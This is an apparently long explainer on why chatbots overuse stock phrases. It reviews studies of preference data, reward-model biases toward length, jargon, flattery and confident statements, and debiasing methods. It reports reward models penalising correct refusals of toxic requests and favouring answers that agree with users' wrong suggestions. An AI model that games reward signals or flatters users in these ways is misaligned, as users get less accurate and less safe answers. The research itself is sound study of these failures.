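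Skimming would also explain "delve" and "nuanced". A hurried reader can take a word as a sign of expertise until they learn to associate it with ChatGPT. After that, they count it against the answer, still without reading closely. Of the three explanations, this one fits the experiments best, although nobody has yet tested it on its own.

### Sentences that say what a thing is not

The words that models overuse change from one model to the next. In the 2024 study's counts, "delves" fell from 183 uses per million words under GPT-3.5 to 23 under the later GPT-4o mini, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a count by the marketing firm Graphite, found that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers, but its rate of telling readers what things are not was 12 times the human rate.

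Rhetoricians call one version of this habit epanorthosis, in which a speaker corrects a statement just made, as in "he was running, or rather, walking briskly". Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, notes that people use it to revise what they have just said, while chatbots tend to use it to replace one claim with a more dramatic one, as in "We do not sell products. We build experiences."

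*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) counted such sentences in texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude and in human writing of the same kinds. In speeches, the models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human orators. In informal answers to questions, they used it less than people did, at 1.3 times per 10,000 words compared with 8.2. Journalism, encyclopedia articles and argumentative essays showed no clear difference. Boggia ran seven comparisons, and neither the speech result nor the informal-answer result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that number. The human orators also included Lincoln and Jefferson, who are not an obvious standard for modern speeches.

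The counting program also mistakes ordinary contrasts for corrections. When Boggia and a colleague checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of the sentences it flagged in model-written text were real corrections, compared with only 17% in human text. The English version has not been checked. If it has the same error rates, and we ignore the cases it misses, the human rate for speeches drops to about 2.5 and the models' rate to about 27, so the models' excess grows from twofold to about elevenfold. In informal answers, the models' apparent underuse nearly disappears. The overuse in speeches is therefore the more reliable finding, though its size is uncertain.

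Boggia also tried several ways to reduce the figure in Italian, where people use it about 12 to 14 times per 10,000 words in argument and oratory.

| Method | Uses per 10,000 words before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, argument | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| Keeping the plainest of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Asking for a plain rewrite | 59.9 | 0 |
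| Demonstration training on 797 plain texts | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| DPO on 570 pairs with the plain text as winner | 60.3 | 68.9 |

Asking the model to stop using the figure of speech worked well. Training a small open model on demonstrations nearly eliminated it. Boggia had trained the change as a detachable add-on, so he could reduce its strength. At three-quarters strength, the model used the figure in argumentative texts at almost exactly the human rate. These trials are small, and Boggia measured only style, so the plainer texts may have lost some of their content.

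The failure of DPO is a problem for the view that preferences pass directly into phrasing. Every pair favored the plain version, and the model learned to rank the pairs correctly, but it used the figure of speech slightly more often than before. This doesn't show that comparisons can't change such a habit, because a company's preference training is vastly larger. Training on demonstrations did succeed, but that doesn't show that demonstrations caused the habit, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

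Boggia nonetheless says preference training is probably the cause, arguing that raters like confident, punchy prose. He didn't compare models before and after tuning or ask any raters. He cites the 2024 study of "delve" as support, but the raters in that study showed no overall preference for the overused words. Further measurements of overuse can't prove that preference training causes it.

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, come closer to the cause by studying the Mandarin equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). Five commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate found in a collection of human texts. The researchers also checked whether the context called for each use. One model, for example, wrote that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was not about finally winning, though nobody had said it was. Of 307 uses by models, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary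 in this way, compared with a third of the 33 human uses the researchers could classify.

They then tracked the construction through the training of five families of open models. It became more common after demonstration training in all five, and more common still after DPO in the two families with a published copy from that stage. But most of the tuned open models used it less than the human writers did, so these increases can't fully explain why the commercial models overuse it.

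In the preference data used to train those two families, winning answers were also more likely than losing ones to contain the construction, by 14.7% in one collection and 26.5% in the other. People did not necessarily choose the winning answers in these collections, and an answer may have won because of something else in it. Peng and colleagues propose training the same model several times, editing the construction in or out of the pairs and changing nothing else, which could separate these possibilities.

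## What large collections of preferences reward

Until someone trains models on edited pairs, as Peng and colleagues propose, the broadest evidence comes from comparisons people have already made. Several collections are public, some with more than 100,000 choices, and two research groups have built tools to find what the preferred answers have in common. Neither group was looking for stock phrases, but their results cover hedging, refusing and mentions of being an AI, and "as a language model" usually comes with at least one of these.

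### Checking forty traits against people's choices

In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues list 40 traits, such as "is more polite" and "ends with a follow-up question". For each pair of answers, an AI annotator (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) marks which answer shows each trait more, or neither if the trait doesn't apply. Their tool then compares these marks with the raters' choices.

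Suppose a collection has 100 pairs and the trait is hedging. The annotator finds that one answer hedges more than the other in 40 pairs and sees no difference in the remaining 60. The trait's *relevance* is therefore 0.4. Within those 40 pairs, the raters chose the answer that hedged more 16 times, so they agreed with the annotator's marks 40% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, rescales this figure so that coin-flipping scores zero:

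kappa = (agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = (0.4 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.2.

The tool's main score is

strength = kappa × relevance = −0.2 × 0.4 = −0.08.

Subtracting losses from wins is a simpler way to get the same number. Hedging won 16 times and lost 24 times, a net loss of 8 in 100 pairs. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and a score near zero can mean that raters hardly care about a trait or that they care a great deal but rarely see it.

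### What arena voters choose

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask two models a question and vote for the better answer. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 of its English conversations from June to August 2024. The win rates below follow from their published kappa values.

| The answer that... | Pairs where the answers differ | Win rate in those pairs | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
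| has more structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 96% | 58% | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 30% | 68% | 0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | 43% | 62% | 0.10 |
| is more concise | 47% | 40% | −0.09 |
| has a more avoidant tone | 11% | 17% | −0.07 |
| acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | 27% | 41% | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | 7% | 13% | −0.05 |

An avoidant tone has a strength of only −0.07 because few pairs differ in it. Where they do differ, the more avoidant answer loses about five times out of six. Answers that admit a limitation do much better, winning 41% of the time. Adding "as a language model" to a useful answer may therefore reduce its chance of winning in the arena only slightly, but an answer that uses the phrase to avoid the question will usually lose.

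These figures depend on the AI annotator's judgement. Two of the researchers checked it by labelling 101 pairs for ten of the traits without seeing its labels. When the annotator and the researchers both marked a trait as applying, they picked the same answer 88% of the time on average. They agreed only 64% of the time on factual correctness, so that row of the table is less reliable. They agreed every time on avoidant tone, but only about 11 of the 101 pairs would be expected to differ in it. The ten traits did not include acknowledging limitations.

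The results can also depend on which model is the annotator. Findeis and colleagues had both Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 compare answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 Chat and GPT-4o. Gemini rated them about equally avoidant, with a strength of 0.01, while Claude rated GPT-5.1 Chat clearly more avoidant, with a strength of 0.32. With Claude as the annotator, the arena table might therefore show more avoidant answers and a different win rate for them.

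### Experts, non-experts and an AI judge

In the MultiPref collection, two experts, two non-experts and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. All favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers, GPT-4 Turbo most strongly and experts least. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For structured formatting, it was 0.22 or 0.23 among experts, about 0.25 among non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo.

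The wordier answer won roughly 66% of the time with experts, 69% with non-experts and 70% with GPT-4 Turbo. These gaps are small, but their order fits the suggestion that raters who can't easily judge the content rely more on how an answer looks. Findeis and colleagues similarly suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules of thumb. A developer who replaced experts with GPT-4 Turbo would have rewarded length and formatting slightly more. That model dates from 2024, and newer judges may behave differently.

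The three collections that Findeis and colleagues studied differ much more over caution. The third is PRISM, whose participants talked to chatbots about values and controversial subjects. These are the win rates in pairs where the answers differ:

| The answer that... | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a more avoidant tone | 17% | 49% | 41% |
| refuses to answer | 13% | 59% | 34% |
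| acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | 41% | 53% | 48% |
| includes more ethical considerations | 49% | 66% | 64% |

Arena voters penalise avoidance unusually heavily. MultiPref's raters were indifferent to it and slightly favoured refusals, although only 5% of their pairs differed in that respect. The prompts also differed between collections, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of who was judging. MultiPref, for example, takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain requests that a model ought to refuse.

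### Finding features without a list

A fixed list of traits leaves out any that its makers didn't think of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derived the traits from the data instead. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns 32 features and rebuilds each difference using only about four of them. This limit pushes the network towards features that represent recurring differences, such as emojis in only one of the answers.

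The features start out as nameless numbers. To label one, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what sets the two answers apart. A smaller model tests the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that fail. Only then do they bring in the raters' choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(α + β × *z* + γ × *l*).

Here *z* measures how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and *l* is the difference in their word counts. The fitting procedure estimates the constant α along with β and γ. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between the two scores split into a part for the feature and a part for length. A positive β means that having more of the feature is associated with winning, even when the two answers are equally long.

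Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate. An effect of +8 points means that an answer wins roughly 54% of the time when it has the feature and 46% when its rival has it instead.

To measure how much the 32 features miss, Movva and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the same choices. On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, so the HH-RLHF findings leave out most of what that collection's raters responded to.

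Another check used Community Alignment, a collection in which some raters wrote why they had chosen an answer. An AI judge found that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The explanations therefore give the method some support, though 40% matched none of the active features.

### The same joke wins on Reddit and loses elsewhere

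Movva and colleagues analysed seven collections, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. One collection consists of Reddit comments written by people, with upvotes as the votes. Informal language added 7 points there, and joking replies also tended to do better. Raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked both. A neutral tone without profanity added 14 points in HH-RLHF, and a neutral, formal tone added 9 in PRISM.

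The other tool showed a similar split. The kappa values that Findeis and colleagues published imply that the more casual answer won about 60% of the time in the arena and 35% in PRISM. If a developer mixes these collections, as many do, the training data will contain opposite preferences about tone.

Refusals divide raters even more sharply. They were the most heavily penalised feature in the arena data, at −31 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that in most of them, one model had rightly refused a toxic request and the other had fulfilled it, often with sexual or violent text. Voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, raters penalised answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, at −14 points.

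Averages can also hide disagreement within a collection. On average, Community Alignment's raters disliked answers in paragraphs, which did 48 points worse than lists. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs, and a chatbot trained on the average would give those people lists.

### Answers that mention being an AI

Some of the features concern how chatbots describe themselves. In PRISM, an answer that did not mention being an AI or a language model gained 8 points, and one that avoided the phrase "As an AI", which is nearly the same as the "as a language model" formula, gained 5. A 5-point gain means that the answer without the phrase wins only about 52 or 53 times in 100.

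Answers in PRISM also gained 5 points for an impersonal tone that avoided first-person opinions. This helps explain why people in the HumT study preferred answers that sounded less human. PRISM's participants seem to have liked impersonal answers best when they included no statement that a machine had written them.

PRISM's setup may have made the phrase less welcome, though. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) report that they told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer. "As a language model trained by OpenAI" would use up 14% of that limit. They also collected the conversations in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, when 84% of participants had already used a chatbot or a product containing one, so some may have been tired of the phrase. Participants also penalised answers that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic,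 by 14 points, and "As an AI" would naturally appear in such answers.

In the arena data, Movva and colleagues found that answers lost only 3 points for saying "it's an AI with no personal experiences or opinions". Only seven of the 22 arena features reliably predicted votes, and an effect this small could be due to chance. Answers lost 21 points for cautious, noncommittal framing and 31 for refusing. Arena voters seem to object mainly to the hedging or refusal that follows the disclaimer.

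HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022, is the closest of these collections in time to ChatGPT's training. Its preferences favor answers that don't mention "robots, aliens, or human status" by 10 points. Such mentions may include some disclaimers, but an answer about aliens could lose for many other reasons. In Tulu, a collection assembled to train open models, statements about being an AI and its abilities or limits count against an answer by 20 points, although people did not necessarily choose the winners there.

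None of these results shows a reward for self-description. If OpenAI's raters ranked the formula highly, as Leike recalled, they were responding to something missing from these collections.

Raters' instructions may be one reason their preferences differ. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave PRISM's participants no definition of a good answer, whereas OpenAI's raters had a list of criteria. Someone who has just read that truthfulness matters may value a disclaimer that a casual visitor to a website finds tedious.

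The answers shown alongside the stock phrase may have mattered more. OpenAI's raters may have compared it with a false claim to have sent an email, which would have made the phrase an easy choice. By 2024, the competing answer in the arena probably came from another company's chatbot that simply did the task, and the phrase would have looked like an excuse.

The phrase "as a language model" could also have won or lost comparisons because of the refusals it introduced, since HH-RLHF's raters rewarded models for turning down harmful requests and arena voters punished them for it. The three explanations are compatible, and each fits the recollections of OpenAI's staff better than the idea that people simply like the phrase.

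### Raters can only choose between answers that differ

PRISM could show a dislike of "As an AI" only because some answers contained the phrase while the answers they were compared with did not. If every answer in a collection began with the phrase, the raters' choices could not show that they disliked it. Movva and colleagues call the differences within pairs a collection's measurable preferences, and the differences that predict the raters' choices its expressed preferences.

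PRISM and Community Alignment show how much this depends on the way researchers produce the answers. For both collections, researchers asked people to start conversations about their values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 different models, which varied in tone and in whether they would discuss abortion or religion at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers expressing "diverse values", so the answers recommended different things, such as luxury or budget options, in a fairly consistent style. None of the 31 features that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment concerns a chatbot describing itself. The raters may have had strong views about that, but they could rarely express them by choosing between these answers.

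Comparisons between collections can mislead when answers differ in a feature much less often in one collection than in the other. Bold and italic text has a strength of 0.08 in the arena and only 0.01 in PRISM, but the answers differed in their use of it in 60% of arena pairs and just 2% of PRISM pairs. When they did differ, PRISM's participants chose the answer with more bold and italics about 68% of the time, compared with 57% for arena voters.

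In PRISM, each conversation opened with answers from up to four models, which the participant scored on a sliding scale. After that, the participant chose between two answers from the model that had scored highest. Kirk and colleagues found that these later answers were more alike in style and content than the opening ones, and that their scores were closer together.

OpenAI's comparisons for ChatGPT resembled these later turns, because the alternatives all came from the model in training, so a strong habit could appear in every one. In the arena, models from different companies compete, so people have a better chance to vote against one company's stock phrases. This may partly explain why hedging counts so heavily against an answer in the arena data, though the voters and their questions differ too.

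### Features that win together

Both tools find correlations. Findeis and colleagues point out that a trait can correlate with winning even if no rater had it in mind. Many traits also occur together. Avoidant answers tend to be refusals, and the answers that the annotator marks as more correct tend to be longer, better formatted and more confident. Movva and colleagues control for length, a common source of confusion, but their results can't show whether removing "As an AI" from an otherwise unchanged answer would make it win more often.

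In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost by 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. In one example, a beginner asked for help building a website, and the losing answer began by telling them to consider the site's environmental impact. The raters probably rejected such advice because it was irrelevant to the request, not because they had anything against the environment. An average effect for disclaimers can mislead in the same way, because it combines relevant disclaimers with irrelevant ones.

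A reward model can learn the correlation regardless of its cause. Movva and colleagues showed this with refusals. They trained a reward model on the arena votes and tested whether it could pick the safe answer to a risky request. The model scored 8.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. They then reversed the recorded choices in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its performance on the rest of the test, including mathematics and following instructions, did not measurably change.

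## How a reward model turns choices into scores for wording

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on arena votes, and it gave refusals lower scores because a refusal helped predict which answer had lost. Training can use anything in the text that predicts the winner, including wording that no rater noticed.

### Phrases that accompany good answers

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs, each with a thorough answer and a brief one, and choose the thorough answer 70 times. The phrase "it is important to note" appears only in the thorough answer in 60 pairs, only in the brief answer in 10, and in neither in the other 30. The raters ignore the phrase, so the thorough answer wins 70% of the time in all three groups.

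An answer with the phrase still wins 42 of the 60 pairs where it is the thorough one and three of the 10 where it is the brief one. That makes 45 wins in 70, or 64%. How many points the phrase earns depends on how well the reward model can recognise thoroughness. These are the best-fitting scores under the Bradley–Terry formula:

| What the reward model can detect | Points for thoroughness | Points for the phrase |
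|---|---|---|
| Only the phrase | – | 0.59 |
| The phrase, and the more thorough answer in 80% of pairs | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Both, without error | 0.85 | 0 |

In the middle row, where mistakes about thoroughness are assumed to be unrelated to the phrase, the phrase raises an answer's score more than thoroughness does. The phrase is the better clue because the answer containing it is the thorough one in 60 of the 70 pairs where it appears, or 86%. A network can easily spot a fixed string of words, but it has to understand the question and the answer to tell whether the answer is thorough. More pairs of the same kind help only if they teach the reward model to recognise thoroughness better.

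If the phrase appeared in every thorough answer and no brief one, even perfect detection wouldn't show how much each contributed, because any division of the 0.85 points between thoroughness and the phrase would predict the same choices. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove more generally in *RRM* that ordinary training can't always distinguish a feature that caused a preference from one that only accompanied the cause. In their example, 80% of the winning answers in a collection are longer, so a reward model could predict 80% of the choices from length alone. They list the stock opening "Sure, here is the response:" among the features that might earn credit this way.

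### How few pairs it takes

A rare phrase appears in few training pairs. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a few pairs can still affect a reward model's scores, using formatting instead of phrases. They deleted every pair containing the formatting from a training collection, then added a few in which a formatted answer beat the same answer without the formatting. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs for each feature, where the two answers again differed only in formatting. The table shows how often the formatted version scored higher.

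| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold type | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.14% is about one pair in 700. The added pairs were unusually informative because only the formatting could explain why one answer won, and the researchers had removed any pairs that might have taught the opposite. Raising a phrase's score through ordinary preference data would probably take more pairs, because the answers differ in many other ways. The percentages show how often the formatted answer scored higher, but they don't measure how much higher it scored.

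Of the features Zhang and colleagues tested on existing models, an affirmative tone is the closest to a stock phrase. The affirmative version won 89% of its comparisons when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but the results from six open models ranged from 21% to 85%. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), ten reward models scored single words as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and also ranked them very differently, even when the models came from the same developer. A phrase that one company's reward model scores highly could therefore lose points with another's.

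### Padding, jargon and flattery

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models treat length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness by building pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these features. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to have more of one feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Because rewriting also changes a text in unintended ways, the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other and left out the original.

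The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, they used questions that state an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-technology research, where a vague answer is plainly worse. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were participants in the United States and Britain, except for the vagueness pairs, which the researchers judged themselves.

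Four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, scored the padded answer higher in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. The models scored the answer with jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, and people preferred it in 20.9%. The models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time, and their scores differed from the human majority's choice in more than half of those pairs. They scored the answer with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people chose it. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, the reward models somewhat less often, and three chatbots acting as judges roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

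(The list result carries an extra doubt. The instruction that the paper prints for removing lists is the one for removing flattery. That is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used it, the list pairs did not differ as intended.)

The reward models also disagreed with people in more than half of the jargon pairs. Two judges choosing independently, one picking jargon 47.5% of the time and the other 20.9%, would disagree on about 49% of pairs. The reward models' scores therefore gave almost no indication of which answer people would prefer.

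Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer used list formatting, it had won 65.5% of the time. Answers with jargon had won 54.4% of such ordinary comparisons, where only one answer used it, but they lost about four times in five when jargon was the main difference between the two answers. The same reversal appears with length. Arena voters chose the wordier answer 58% of the time, but people in this experiment rejected padding two times in three.

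These comparisons used different judges and questions, so other explanations are possible, but the pattern matches the worked example. Jargon and length often accompany the knowledge and detail that people want, and a reward model that can't fully separate them rewards both. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise suggest that people notice a feature more when it appears alone than when it is mixed with others, as it is in training data.

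Scoring also removes the raters' uncertainty. A win rate of 65.5% for lists corresponds to a lead of about 0.64 points. A reward model that learned exactly that lead would predict that raters choose the list about two times in three, but it would score the list higher every time the two answers were otherwise equal. A reward model can therefore score lists higher almost every time without exaggerating the raters' preference.

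### When a correction goes too far

Developers have known for years about the preference for length, and some now select their training data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and among the best on a public leaderboard. They used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the two correct versions above the wrong answer equally often.

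None of the five did. An older model from 2023 barely separated right answers from wrong ones when both were of normal length, but it usually ranked a correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was wordy. Several of the newer models had the opposite fault and gave a correct answer a lower score when it was made wordier, so a short wrong answer sometimes scored higher. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the data selection meant to prevent a preference for length.

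The researchers also tested a fixed phrase, which is rare in this research, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. When the correct answer had this opening, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly. A disclaimer about being a language model is a different kind of statement, but it often introduces a hedge, and these models penalised hedging even where it was appropriate.

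### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to delete the pairs that contain the feature. When Zhang and colleagues did this for lists and bold type, they lost 57% of their data. The reward model stopped favouring either feature, but became less accurate on all four parts of RewardBench, which tests whether reward models give higher scores to answers known to be better. On difficult chat questions, its accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

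Training a reward model to give two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, worked better. A penalty during training reduced the quality score's tendency to rise with the amount of formatting, and the formatting score could be dropped afterwards. Bold type then won 50.5% of its tests and lists 53%, with little loss of accuracy. The penalty was unstable for rare features such as bold type, which was missing from many batches of training data, and a single phrase would often be rarer still. The first version for bold cut accuracy on ordinary chat questions from 98.3% to 84.2%. Grouping the pairs that contained bold type, and skipping the penalty elsewhere, solved the problem.

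Another approach is to add training pairs in which the answer with the feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs where neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. It fell by only three points for length and rose by about four or five for lists and flattery, all within the margin of error. The models had not been overvaluing lists or flattery compared with people, so there was little to correct. The further training barely changed their RewardBench scores.

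Fein and colleagues left the training alone and corrected the scores as the reward model produced them. Just before it gives a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, *h*, called its activations. The researchers averaged these for answers with a feature, subtracted the average for answers without it, and scaled the result to a length of one. This gives a direction *p* that stands for the feature. They then removed that component from each new answer:

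*h*(corrected) = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*.

The correction narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers and reduced the penalty for hedging. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the first test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and did not change with the hedging correction. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

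Removing a direction did not work for agreement with the user. On questions they could otherwise get right, the reward models favored answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right. Fein and colleagues found another bias that they think removing a single direction can't fix. Rewards rose or fell slightly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Stock phrases are part of what makes a text typical of one model, so they may gain or lose points as part of a whole style.

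Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, kept every training pair but changed how much each one counted. They estimated how giving a pair more weight would affect a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, a test that varies both the correctness and the style of answers. In the test's easy pairs, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and in its hard pairs this is reversed. They then calculated weights for the training pairs that should improve results on the hard pairs but worsen them on the easy ones, and retrained the model.

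Accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 42.4%, which is worse than guessing, to 56.6%. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy pairs and by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2. With a more detailed target, accuracy rose by only 10.2 points on the hard pairs and fell by only 5.6 on the easy ones, but it fell by 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. Some loss on the easy pairs is expected, since a model that relied on style had been getting them right for the wrong reason.

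The same test can show when a correction merely reverses a bias. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied an earlier length correction to one reward model. Its accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard pairs but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy pairs. The corrected model did much better when the correct answer was the plain one, so style still affected its scores. Their own method, which holds fewer than 2% of the network's units at typical values, avoided this reversal but changed overall accuracy by less than one point.

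In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) prepare a separate correction for each of several features, then choose which to apply to a new set of answers. The method raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by an average of 8.3 points across five reward models.

### Moving the problem elsewhere

Training a reward model to resist some biases can strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues examined a reward model before and after other researchers had trained it to resist several biases, not including formatting. After the training, its preference for bold type was weaker, but it favoured lists in 84% of tests, up from 68.5%.

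In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in a chatbot. They trained a small Llama model using a reward model's scores, with points deducted for length. With the largest deduction, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 170, as intended. But the chatbot also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the deduction left both figures roughly unchanged. Removing hedges is one way to shorten an answer, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

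Lamparth and colleagues prove mathematically that testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers can't rule out this kind of shift. A developer has to train a chatbot on the corrected scores, or at least use them to select its answers, and then measure what else has changed. The researchers reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to show that a bias had gone without another taking its place. A developer who follows this advice still learns only about the features they measured.

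### Phrases that nobody has listed

A developer who suspects a particular phrase can easily test it by scoring a few hundred answers with and without it. Those answers could then serve as examples for most of the repairs above. Phrases that nobody has thought to test are a harder problem.

One solution is to make irrelevant features useless for predicting the winner, without having to identify them. Liu, Xiong and colleagues add training pairs that include answers to other prompts. For a question about freezing rice, any answer about rice beats an answer about mortgages, even if the mortgage answer contains "it is important to note". Two answers about mortgages count as a tie, even if only one contains the phrase. The method raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%.

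This method could reduce the credit for a phrase that appears in answers to all kinds of questions. But a reward model might learn to ignore the phrase only when both answers are off-topic, and still reward it when comparing on-topic answers. The method also assumes that irrelevant features don't depend on the prompt, but "as a language model" is informative in answers to only some questions.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) starts with the qualities that make an answer good, as named by a language model. The training adds pairs of answers that differ in those qualities, along with pairs marked as ties that differ only in other ways. This improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model can in theory recover the factors behind genuine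 preferences without any measure of the irrelevant ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also avoids labelling irrelevant features, on the grounds that developers usually don't know which ones a reward model relies on.

These methods might reduce the credit for an unlisted phrase without anyone learning that it had been getting credit. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that can identify such features by searching preference data, without a list, for anything that gives away which answer was preferred. In the safety questions of RewardBench 2, it found that apologetic refusals almost perfectly predicted which answer the benchmark counts as better. ChatGPT used "as a language model" in a similar setting, although the program examined the benchmark's answers, not a reward model's scores.

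He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, come closest to a complete procedure. They train a language model to read two answers and suggest, in ordinary words, why a reward model scored one higher. A program tests each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. He and colleagues train the language model on the results, collect the suggested features that seem unrelated to quality, and build new training pairs in which the answer with such a feature is marked as worse.

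Between 38% and 48% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's, so most of the trained explainer's suggestions were still wrong or incomplete. It can find a phrase only if some of the pairs it reads differ in their use of that phrase. A person or a model must also decide which of the confirmed features are irrelevant. Whether "as a language model" is irrelevant depends on the question.

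## How optimisation turns a slight preference into a habit

If raters choose the version of an answer with "it is important to note" 55 times in 100, an accurate reward model scores that version about 0.2 points higher. How often the finished chatbot uses the phrase depends on the optimisation step, which can turn a 55:45 split among raters into a chatbot that opens nearly every answer with it.

### From a lead in score to a rate of use

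The quantity that RLHF maximises, average reward minus β times the distance from the reference model, has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. Dividing by a small β magnifies differences in reward. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 points becomes 2, and exp(2) is about 7.4. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same equation, so in theory both methods lead to the same chatbot.

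Take answer A to the rice question and answer B, which differs only in its opening phrase. Dividing B's equation by A's removes Z:

new odds of B against A = reference odds × exp((reward of B − reward of A) / β).

If raters prefer B with probability *p*, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the gap between the rewards at log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The exponential undoes the logarithm, which leaves

new odds = reference odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β).

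Suppose the reference model opens 5% of such answers with the phrase (odds of 1 to 19) and β is 0.1. Training then raises the raters' odds to the tenth power.

| Win rate of the phrase | Its odds grow by a factor of | Use after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5% |
| 52.4% | 2.6 | 12% |
| 55% | 7.4 | 28% |
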